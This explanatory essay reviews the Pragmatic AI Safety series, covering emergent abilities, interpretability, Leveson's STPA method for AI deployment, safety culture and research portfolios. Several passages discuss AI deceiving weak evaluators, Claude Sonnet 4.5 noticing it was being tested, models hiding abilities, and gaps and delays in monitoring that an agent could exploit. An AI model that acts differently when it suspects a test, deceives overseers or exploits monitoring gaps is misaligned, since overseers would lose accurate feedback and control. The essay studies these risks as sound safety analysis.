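Gall's two sayings about size seem to have conflicting implications for experiments on small models. He says that a large system made by expanding a small one does not behave like the small one, which suggests that these experiments are unreliable. But they look essential if, as he also says, a complex system that works has invariably evolved from a simple system that worked.

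The sayings are compatible if success on a small system is necessary but not sufficient for success on a large one. Hendrycks and Woodside reasoned roughly that if researchers cannot align a simple system, they probably cannot align a complicated one, so they should start with today's models but not assume that an aligned model will stay aligned when they scale it up. In practice, a developer would enlarge the system in steps and repeat the safety tests after each one. The sayings do not settle how large a step can safely be or which results are likely to carry over, and a developer has to decide both. Experiments give some answers for limited increases in size. For example, the training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found still worked on models a few times larger, but nobody can infer from this what would happen at a hundred times the size.

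Gall's saying about evolved systems fits the research organisation better than the network. Developers usually train a new large model from random starting values, so it does not literally grow out of the previous one, but the training recipe, the tests and the experience of the people using them do evolve.

A LessWrong commenter noticed a different conflict. Hendrycks and Woodside had written that, because of creative destruction, broad efforts such as building up the field would have done more good in the past than work on particular techniques. They had also written that recruiting researchers depends on interesting, well-defined problems. The commenter thought that anyone who followed both pieces of advice might struggle to find a direction. One solution is to treat the well-defined problems mainly as a way to train people. That makes sense to a funder, but a student may not want to spend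 two years on a problem that could become obsolete.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The warning about scaling up depends on how abruptly models change as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, published by Jason Wei and colleagues in June 2022, shortly after the post, defined an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On a number of tasks, models scored no better than chance until they reached a certain size, at which point scores rose steeply.

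Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is 20 symbols long and counts as correct only if every symbol is right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^20. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the score goes from about 1% to 12% to 82%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the scores seem to show a sudden breakthrough. On a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, one of which was all-or-nothing in this way. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing measures that would create them.

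This does not explain every jump. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. The pattern held even under measures that give partial credit.

For safety, an all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An attack on a computer network that needs 20 steps fails if any step fails, so smooth progress on each step could still increase the danger fairly suddenly. The dispute matters because, if there is a smooth underlying quantity, developers can measure it in small models and estimate when the dangerous ability will arrive. Hendrycks and Woodside were right to expect new abilities, but new abilities can still be predictable.

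### The argument about reductionism

Hendrycks and Woodside saw the central lesson of complex-systems theory as "reductionism is not enough". By reductionism they meant splitting a system into isolated parts, analysing each one and combining the results. They argued that this is misleading because there is feedback between the parts, and that even studying the parts in pairs does not capture everything.

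Phil Goetz, who comments on the EA Forum as philgoetz, replied that this common claim was false. He argued that it assumes a reductionist must connect the parts with linear equations, in which effects are proportional to causes. Researchers can instead write nonlinear rules for how the parts interact and run them forward step by step. His examples were models of epidemics and proofs that neural network training converges. Such methods may give only probabilities, but he thought certainty was available only in pure mathematics and logic.

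The standard epidemic model shows what he had in mind. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N,

recoveries = γ × I,

where β is the rate at which an infected person would pass on the disease if everyone else could catch it, and γ is the share of infected people who recover in a day. New infections depend on S multiplied by I, so the model is nonlinear. It still yields clear results. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, each early case leads to three more, and the epidemic stops growing once only a third of the population can still catch the disease. Nobody could have discovered this by studying a single patient, but it follows from simple facts about individuals and how they meet.

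Covid-19 also showed a weakness of such models. People became careful when cases rose and relaxed when they fell, so β kept changing. In Steinhardt's account, society behaved at times as though it aimed to have each case lead to about one more, and many policies had surprisingly little effect. A modeller can let β depend on the news, but then needs to know how people respond to news, and can't learn that from the biology of the virus.

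Goetz was right that the post's definition is too strong, because many nonlinear systems can be analyzed part by part. When this fails, it is usually because the parts change in response to the whole. This clearly happens in the research community, but it is much less clear whether it happens in a trained network once its weights are fixed.

He also found the post less radical than it sounded. He wrote that it was an attempt to understand a nonlinear system by breaking it into separate considerations and listing them. He granted that this was about the best anyone could do when the aim was to manage a research community, but he would have preferred a mathematical analysis of which AI designs are stable.

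### Steinhardt's version

Steinhardt took up the theme in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023) and credited Hendrycks as an early proponent. Steinhardt focused more narrowly on complex *adaptive* systems, whose parts adjust to their surroundings and to each other, and argued that attempts to control them tend to backfire. For example, new highways attract new drivers until congestion is worse than before, and predators brought in to eat an invasive species also eat native ones.

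Hendrycks and Woodside had drawn mostly general conclusions about research strategy, while Steinhardt drew several about how to train a model. He warned against starting with careless human evaluators and improving them gradually, because a model could learn to fool the weak ones and then get better at deception as the evaluators improved. He compared this to giving low doses of antibiotics, which let resistant bacteria survive. If oversight were good from the start, a model would have to make a large leap to deceive anyone successfully. He also wanted models to learn to stop pursuing a goal after a certain point, just as regulations limit how much risk a bank can take on.

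Steinhardt also applied Gall's saying about simple systems to the network itself, treating the model early in its training as the simple system. If a model acquires bad goals during pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns from a large amount of text, he would not expect later adjustments to remove them. He therefore suggested working on safety throughout pretraining and leaving tool use until afterwards. This advice is more specific than anything Hendrycks and Woodside drew from the same saying. It is also easier to test, since a researcher can train two models, introduce the safety material early in one and late in the other, and compare them.

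One reader replied that Steinhardt's reasoning was nearly circular, since people call a system complex partly because it is hard to control. His formal definition avoids this problem because it refers only to interacting parts that adapt. The reader's objection that most of his examples describe a single attempt at control is harder to answer, because in practice people try something, see what happens and try again. Central banks, for example, misjudge interest rates and then change them. Steinhardt also dismissed modularity, or building a system from separate units, partly because the branches of the US government have found ways to exceed their powers. The reader pointed out that he had not asked how much worse things would have been without the separation.

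A second reader accepted the general picture but was more pessimistic, arguing that people can't oversee a model well once it is much more capable than they are. If so, the antibiotic strategy works only while the overseers stay ahead of the model.

Steinhardt himself raised the most serious objection, which is that drivers, bacteria and companies are adaptive agents, while neurons are not. He answered that groups of neurons might come to act like agents within a network, much as a compulsion can persist in a person's brain against their wishes. He added that a model in use is part of a larger system that includes its users. The point about users is sound, because people change their behaviour to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The point about groups of neurons was speculation, and Steinhardt acknowledged that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in deep networks.

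### Interpretability as a test

Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by looking inside it. In the most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers identify what small pieces of a network compute and then trace how the pieces combine. This approach should produce disappointing results if analysing the parts of a network cannot explain the whole.

Kevin Wang and colleagues had an early success in 2022, when they worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, finishes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 components, some of which copy the right name into the output. But when they disabled the copying components, others that had been nearly idle took over much of the job. A researcher who had tested each component by removing it would have concluded that the main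 ones hardly mattered. This fits well with Hendrycks and Woodside's warning that separating the parts distorts the system. Even so, Wang and colleagues found the backup components, which improved their explanation.

By 2025 researchers could do something similar with a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of what the model did.

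Earlier that year, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had set out the field's unsolved problems. It was written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other groups, including Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey.

Hendrycks thought the problems were fundamental. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott applied the argument of the third post to mechanistic interpretability. They argued that researchers should not expect to understand a network from its neurons up, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking every molecule. They doubted that anyone could compress a model occupying terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, finding the patterns of activity across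 a whole network that correspond to something like honesty and then adjusting them. Hendrycks had helped develop this approach, called representation engineering.

The argument from compression counts against a complete account of a network, one that would let a developer certify that nothing dangerous remained anywhere in it. It does not rule out partial explanations, because an explanation does not have to reproduce everything a system does. A doctor can explain a heart attack without describing every cell, and Wang's 26 components account for one behaviour in a sentence or two.

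Google DeepMind's researchers soon gave up that hope as a working aim, mainly because of experimental results. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of "features" from a very long list, with only a few active at a time. In early 2025 the team reported that the autoencoders did worse than much simpler detectors at the practical task of spotting harmful requests. In December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they were moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". They would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure their progress by experiment. In a talk a day later, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described testing methods on proxy tasks, which are much like the microcosms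 of Pragmatic AI Safety.

One case that had influenced Nanda came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in safety tests but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model behaved somewhat worse. They learned something important about the whole model without knowing how most of its parts worked.

Anthropic's own team moved in the same direction. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into components, but in December 2026 Lindsey announced that it would concentrate on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, but most of Lindsey's reasons have little to do with whether one is possible. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading that reasoning could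 miss more. There had also been real incidents to investigate, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers. A team might postpone a complete account for those reasons even if it expected to succeed eventually.

Some of the tools that replaced the complete account are simple. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in 2026, shows which concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. To build it, they measure how a small change in the activity at one layer would alter what happens later, then average the measurement over many positions in text. The result for each layer is a single linear map, the simplest kind of mathematical translation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the average by grouping similar activity and discarding the groups that gave poor readings, which made the lens more reliable at revealing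 the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Networks are nonlinear, so the success of a linear tool supports Goetz's view that nonlinearity alone does not make a system impossible to analyse. Anthropic monitors its models with tools that turn internal activity into text, although Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

The most direct challenge to Hendrycks and Woodside came in October 2026 from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Researchers had long known of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Superposition was the main reason for building sparse autoencoders, and it fits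 the claim that networks spread partial concepts over many neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field had misread the evidence. When he and others first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. He found that ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the model's size or training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He reports that most neurons now make sense even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, part of what looked like the natural complexity of neural networks was a fault in one old design.

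Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. It concerns what the parts do, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside made a claim about the whole. Interpretable neurons would refute their claim if someone could use them to predict, before running a model, how it will behave in an untested situation.

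## What did the series borrow from safety engineering?

Besides Gall's sayings, the third post drew on research on accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted AI researchers to look for contributing factors, conditions that make an accident more likely without being its single cause, instead of looking for one component that makes a system safe. Much of this comes from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

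Leveson's theory does not depend on Gall's, so a reader who finds Gall unconvincing can still use her method. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) warn readers not to confuse the systems theory behind her work with complexity theory, a later offshoot, and say that engineers need only systems theory. Pragmatic AI Safety treated the two as one subject.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

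Engineers traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments injure someone. They tried to prevent accidents by breaking the chain, in this case with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

Leveson, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), objected that investigators choose more or less arbitrarily where the chain of events behind an accident begins. In 1995 an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, Romeo, and turned the aircraft towards the mountains, where it crashed. An investigator could start the chain with the pilot, who did not check the selection; the chart, which labelled Rozo "R" when the computer did not; the computer,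 which gave no warning that it had picked a distant beacon; the airline, which had not trained its pilots for this; or the lack of an international standard for the databases. Each explanation accounts for the crash, and an investigator who stops at the pilot leaves the other faults in place.

Some accidents involve no failed part. At a chemical plant in England, the programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if a fault occurred. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As its designers had specified, the computer held the water at its current low rate, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

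Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a person, program or organisation, gives instructions to keep a process within safe limits and relies on feedback about how the process responds. Controllers form a hierarchy, with legislators at the top, then regulators, company managers and engineers, and the operating process at the bottom. An accident happens when control is inadequate somewhere in this hierarchy. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, for example, engineers had worried about how its rubber seals behaved in the cold, and earlier flights had damaged some seals, but this feedback did not stop the launch.

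Safety controls also decay over time. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, the plant's managers had cut costs by shutting off refrigeration, postponing maintenance and reducing the workforce. Leveson thinks that if a worker had not left out a safety disk that night, something else would have set off the disaster. Nobody can test that claim directly, but a similar leak the year before makes it believable.

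### Analysing a decision to deploy a model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such weaknesses before an accident. Suppose an AI company is deciding whether to give its engineers a stronger coding agent, a model that writes and runs software largely by itself. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a generic company that uses such an agent and covers most of what the company would need to know to decide.

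First, the analysts define what they want to prevent. A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable, in this case people losing control of the company's code or infrastructure. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One of Carlucci's hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always match or exceed the model's abilities. If they do not, a fallback constraint requires the company to detect the gap and either improve the safeguards or restrict the model.

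Second, they draw a diagram of who controls what. The company's leaders approve models, an oversight team monitors the agent and can shut it down, engineers give it tasks, and the agent changes the code. Test results, logs and warnings travel back up.

Third, they ask how each instruction could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), an application of STPA to machine-learning products, uses a checklist of six ways in which this can happen. For the instruction "approve the new model", the answers might be:

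| Problem with the approval | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | Leaders reject a well-secured model, and engineers go on using an older one with a known flaw |
| Incorrect | Leaders approve a model that can get around the safeguards |
| Mistimed | Leaders approve it before the safety tests finish |
| In the wrong order | Engineers get access before the oversight team has adjusted its monitors |
| Prolonged | A trial approval stays in force after the model gains new permissions |
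| Stopped early | Leaders withdraw the model halfway through a job, leaving changes that nobody has checked |

Fourth, they look for reasons why each of these might happen. Engineers might get access too soon because everyone assumed that monitors that had caught the old model's mistakes would also catch the new one's. The model might have behaved well in testing because it recognised the tests. A rival might have just released something better, and perhaps nobody had clear authority to wait. They use these scenarios to set requirements, such as testing the monitors on the new model before any engineer can use it and naming a person who can withdraw it.

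The same method exposes problems of timing. The oversight team can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues found a 30-minute monitoring delay in the public material they used. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, before anyone began deciding what to do, so even an off switch that worked perfectly could be useless.

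STPA produces requirements and does not estimate probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their hazards because nobody has published the data needed to estimate how often each would occur or how bad it would be. A company with limited staff would have to rank them itself.

### The factors around the machine

Hendrycks and Woodside did not carry out an STPA. They took from this literature a list of factors that tend to influence hazards, which fall roughly into five groups:

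- Pressure from outside: laws and regulations, public opinion, the views of powerful people, and competitors who may have lower safety standards.
- Management: internal rules, pressure to deliver quickly, rewards for speed, retaliation against whistleblowers, the size of the safety team, and its share of the budget and computing power.
- Daily operation: alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding after too many false warnings, and cuts to inspection and maintenance.
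- Design: defence in depth (several overlapping safeguards), redundancy (more than one system able to do the same safety task), fail-safes (features that make a failure less harmful), and the cost of making a system safe.
- Safety culture.

The list is useful as a set of questions. A company might discover that its safety team lacks the computing power to test the models it is supposed to approve. But several of the design factors, including redundancy, come from the style of engineering Leveson criticises. In tests of one NASA experimental aircraft, every software problem came from the system that managed redundancy, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

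Overlapping safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions independently, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same actions, they still miss 10% together. Monitors at an AI company might miss the same actions because the developers built them from the same model. Carlucci and colleagues describe how safeguards can also lose their independence more slowly, as the same pressure for productivity loosens permissions, code review and monitoring together.

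### Six weeks in a race

An EA Forum commenter asked who would enforce a safety culture when a company that ignored it could overtake the others. The third post listed competition among its factors but barely discussed this problem.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how he hopes to counter it. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it conflicts with itself because a company has the most influence when it is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

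Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, a company can lose much of its lead by delaying and still reduce the risk only a little.

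Outsiders also had trouble judging whether the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use the time for the next stage of their training. Another thought that such a public deception would prompt someone inside to speak up. In Leveson's terms, the public lacks feedback. Amodei's proposals for legislation would provide some of it through audits and outside evaluators with employee-like access. They would also set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Leveson predicted in 2004 that as companies came under more pressure to reach the market quickly, governments would have to provide the protection the public demanded.

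### Why safety culture came first

Hendrycks and Woodside relied on Leveson when they ranked safety culture first. She wrote in a 2004 paper that studies had found the most important factor in accidents to be management's commitment to safety and the basic safety culture of the organisation or industry. This is plausible because culture affects most of the other factors. Managers who care about safety are more likely to pay for inspections, listen to warnings and accept a delay.

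The series listed five features of a good safety culture. People worry about failures, including kinds that have not happened yet. They distrust simple explanations of what went wrong. They watch closely how a system behaves in practice, and they adapt quickly when it surprises them. Their organisation is also "under-specified", which in the series means that information can spread without following fixed reporting lines.

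These marks come from a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld on organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In a book two years later, Weick and Sutcliffe called the fifth mark "deference to expertise", meaning that decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. The series kept the idea that information should flow freely but left out the transfer of authority. An AI company could meet the series' version by letting any engineer email the chief executive, but might have to let that engineer stop a launch to meet Weick and Sutcliffe's.

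In 2022 many machine learning researchers dismissed talk of safety, and Hendrycks and Woodside did not think it could become a professional norm straight away. They argued that researchers first needed clear problems with metrics, along with funding, workshops and prizes. They thought money alone would not persuade leading researchers, who seemed to want mostly interesting problems, because Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton had kept university posts alongside their jobs at Meta and Google, and Yoshua Bengio had stayed in academia. They also favoured subjects that teach good habits. Work on highly reliable systems, for example, makes researchers think about rare disasters in a way that raising average accuracy does not.

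The psychologist James Reason (1997) gives this proposal some support. He describes safety culture as ways of working and managing that people learn together and that produce safety as a by-product. If he is right, giving people safety work may change their attitudes more than lecturing them would.

But a research field and a company have different cultures. Leveson was writing about managers, who can postpone a product, unlike a PhD student who enjoys working on a robustness benchmark. Well-defined problems might eventually improve company culture if the people who work on them go on to run AI companies, but commercial pressure continues in the meantime. Leveson thinks the struggle for a good safety culture never ends, because people keep adapting to demands for more output at lower cost.

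### Are accidents inevitable?

Hendrycks and Woodside credited their list of factors to Charles Perrow, Todd La Porte, Leveson and others, without mentioning how much the three disagree.

Perrow, a sociologist, developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought two properties made a system prone to disaster. The first was interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The second was tight coupling, where a change in one part spreads rapidly to others and leaves operators little time to respond. Perrow held that accidents in a system with both properties are inevitable, or "normal", and that extra safety devices add complexity and can make matters worse. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant,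 and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

La Porte and his colleagues studied organisations that seemed to prove Charles Perrow wrong, including American air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. They attributed the safety of these high-reliability organisations to agreement that safety mattered as much as performance, constant training, learning from near misses, and redundancy. Junior staff could also act on what they saw, and on a carrier even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing.

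For AI companies, Perrow's view implies that good management cannot make a sufficiently dangerous model acceptable. La Porte's view implies that good management might, if the company trained its staff relentlessly and let any of them halt a deployment. Hendrycks and Woodside seem to fall somewhere in between, since they say that failures are inevitable but catastrophes are not.

Leveson, the series' main authority, rejected both positions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that La Porte's organisations were not a test of Perrow's theory, because they were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so there is usually time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can cancel flights in bad weather during peacetime. La Porte and a colleague had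 themselves written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

No AI company could say that about its models. Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with the space shuttle, which had a little over 4,000 critical components and typically flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. An AI company that releases new models every few months while competing with others is much more like NASA than like a peacetime carrier.

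They also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the coupling as well as add safety devices. For instance, a company could keep an AI agent away from the code that tests it, or release it to a few users at a time. These measures usually reduce speed or usefulness, so competition discourages companies from using them too.

### Does culture prevent accidents?

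Investigators often find a poor safety culture behind a disaster. PolicyBristol (2018), a series of policy reports from the University of Bristol, describes a study of major industrial accidents that grouped the recurring causes under ten headings, including leadership, workers' attitudes and commercial pressure. But a study of accidents alone cannot show how many companies had the same faults and never had an accident.

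Surveys allow a better comparison. Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many survey studies in 2010 and found that workplaces where staff rated the attitude to safety more highly had fewer injuries. However, past injuries predicted these ratings better than the ratings predicted later injuries, so part of the link may exist because accidents make people think badly of their employer's safety. The studies also mostly concern ordinary injuries, which are common enough to count, and a factory with few of these can still be at growing risk of an explosion.

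Hospitals show how slowly large organisations can improve. *Safety III*, a paper that favours Leveson's approach over high-reliability practices, reports that concerted efforts since 1999 have made only limited progress in preventing harm to patients, except in a few targeted areas. Overall, the evidence supports having a safety culture but does not establish that it matters most, especially for rare catastrophes.

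### STPA reaches AI companies

Researchers have since applied Leveson's methods to AI directly. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) used case studies of AI systems to produce PHASE, a guideline for this kind of analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* found that language models were good at working through the checklist of unsafe actions. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) listed how the properties of AI could cause failures in each part of a control system, such as the controller and the sensors. They tried out the resulting prompts on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

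Carlucci and colleagues came closest to the approach the series described. They combined STPA with two related methods, one of which involves reading a company's published safety framework as a design document and checking it for missing pieces. They merged several companies' frameworks with other public material and found about 50 gaps. The public documents described access controls and monitoring in some detail but named nobody responsible for assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, pausing a deployment or updating the access policy. They also authorized one named controller to expand a deployment but didn't authorize anyone to shrink it.

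The other method is to look for ways normal work can gradually weaken good controls. Staff might delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, or keep the old rules after an upgrade changes how the model behaves. Reviewers tend to read an agent's explanation before its code, so they check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of judging it independently. As agents write more of the tests and documentation, any bias they have becomes part of the standard for judging their later work.

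The gaps in the documents are the firmest of these findings because anyone can check them, although companies may have filled them privately. The patterns of decay are hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions, without observing any company's staff, and used language models to suggest some of the candidate patterns. They accept that other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards.

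### Machinery that might resist

Leveson developed her method for systems that do not try to deceive their operators. The EA Forum commenter who asked about enforcement also doubted that systems theory would apply to anything more intelligent than people, because it assumes that the better-informed party controls the other. That assumption is not quite necessary, since regulators often know less than the companies they regulate and still keep them within limits. But regulators need honest feedback, and an AI that hid its abilities would corrupt the information that every controller above it relied on.

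Researchers who use these methods acknowledge the problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that their method for studying gradual decay assumes people and systems are doing their best, which would be false of an agent trying to evade its monitors. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI at least as capable as people, and say there can be no evidence yet. They also have not fully dealt with AI that improves itself or systems with no single controller.

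A broader doubt is whether careful management is enough to make AI safe. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's outlook "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If nobody knows how to align a very capable model, a company could follow every procedure and still lose control of it. In an STPA, the company would at least record the missing knowledge as a constraint it cannot meet, which is a reason not to deploy.

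Leveson's work is also hard to reconcile with the series' advice to make progress by tinkering. *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her work, describes her as highly critical of "fly-fix-fly", the practice of running a system, waiting for an accident and then correcting the fault. She objects because a single accident with nuclear weapons or a reactor may be intolerable. Hendrycks and Woodside could answer that they meant experiments on small models, where failures do little harm. That answer is weaker for a company that already uses its most capable model to write its own software, because an experiment with that model is also a deployment.

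## Should a research community spread its bets?

If accidents have many contributing factors, people can make them less likely in many ways, some quite indirect. In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside concluded from this that alignment researchers should stop expecting every project to reduce existential risk by an obvious route, and that the research community should support many kinds of work at once, even if each researcher specialises. A reader could accept either conclusion without the other. For example, a community could support many kinds of work that all have an obvious route to reducing risk.

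### Direct and diffuse impact

The series used "direct impact" for effects that come through a short, simple chain of causes. A researcher who finds a way to catch a model lying can say exactly how that would help. "Diffuse" impact comes from changing the conditions around the problem. Recruiting researchers, for example, increases the number of people available to solve technical problems. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that caring only about safety mechanisms was the same mistake as thinking computer security is all about firewalls.

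Pragmatic AI Safety gave several examples from outside AI. Fewer children die as a country gets richer, though people usually can't credit the wealth with saving a particular child. Avoiding cigarettes is a good way to avoid cancer, even though some smokers never get it.

Researchers learned that smoking is harmful by comparing many people. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that nobody can do this for existential risk, since no one could make observations after such a catastrophe. They relied instead on factors that had helped in other dangerous industries. In *SERI MATS*, a written exercise on the series, Kay objected that diffuse factors are hard to measure and therefore hard to make a strong case for, and wanted at least a poll of experts. Kay also doubted that safety culture was separate from the safety team's size and budget, since they affect one another. An evaluator who scored all three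 could count the same improvement three times.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "simplistic" to demand that all safety work reduce risk directly, and their worksheet has separate questions for direct and diffuse effects. They filled it in for several existing papers. For a theorem showing that optimal agents tend to seek power, they listed power-seeking under direct effects and greater agreement among researchers that power-seeking matters under diffuse effects. For a method of training image classifiers to resist attacks, they listed safety culture as a diffuse effect because the work created a metric. They could say the same of almost any paper with a benchmark, so the question about diffuse effects does little to separate useful projects from useless ones.

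Hendrycks and Woodside knew that a loose standard made it easier for research to drift from its purpose. They warned that even people who began with the right motive might come to care about a substitute for their original goal. For example, a group might study strange images to learn how a model could recognise an unfamiliar situation, and a few years later be competing for higher scores on those images. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore still wanted researchers to explain how their work would help, however long the explanation, and they accepted that some work promoted as relevant to existential risk was useless.

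Some researchers have since moved back towards direct impact. Nanda, for example, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that he wanted his team's proxy tasks to connect to concrete safety goals.

### The case for a portfolio

Hendrycks and Woodside thought an individual often does best to pick the approach with the highest expected value (its average result across possible outcomes, weighted by probability) and become very good at it. But if the whole community picks the same approach and it fails, the community has no alternative. They compared the community to an investor, who would not put all their money into one company. They also worried that researchers who judge projects in similar ways could each make a sensible choice and all end up in the same area.

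A portfolio also lets people work while they disagree. Researchers did not know whether AI would improve suddenly or gradually, but Hendrycks and Woodside saw no need to settle that before starting, because the community could prepare for both.

Pragmatic AI Safety also argues that the harm from neglecting a problem grows faster the longer the neglect lasts. If the harm grows with the square of the time, ten straight years of neglect do 100 units of harm, while ten separate years, each followed by some work on the problem, do 10 in total. This describes maintenance well but is less convincing for research, because some problems get easier while people wait. For example, safety researchers in 2009 had no large language models to study.

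Hendrycks and Woodside used the safety community's own research portfolio as an example of a bad one. They wrote that, until shortly before 2022, the community had put a very large share of its resources into reinforcement learning, which a few early safety researchers may have seen as the most promising route to AGI. People working on other kinds of deep learning were told they should switch because reinforcement learning was "strictly more general", meaning that one can restate an ordinary prediction task as a task with rewards. But restating a task does not make it easier to solve, and most of the wider field was working on deep learning without rewards. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the community's leaders could easily have avoided the mistake by diversifying.

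Betting on reinforcement learning looked less like a mistake at the time. A reader of the third post recalled the optimism after AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion Go player in 2016. Reinforcement learning programs could practise in cheap simulations, whereas other methods seemed to need expensive labels from people. Reinforcement learning also later returned as a way to train language models, so dropping it completely in 2022 would have been a mistake too. This history supports spreading effort more than it supports the series' preference for deep learning over reinforcement learning.

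### Does variance matter?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum who worked on interpretability thought the comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of results around their average, and many will accept a lower expected profit in return. The commenter saw no reason to make that trade in AI safety, where the aim is to make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible.

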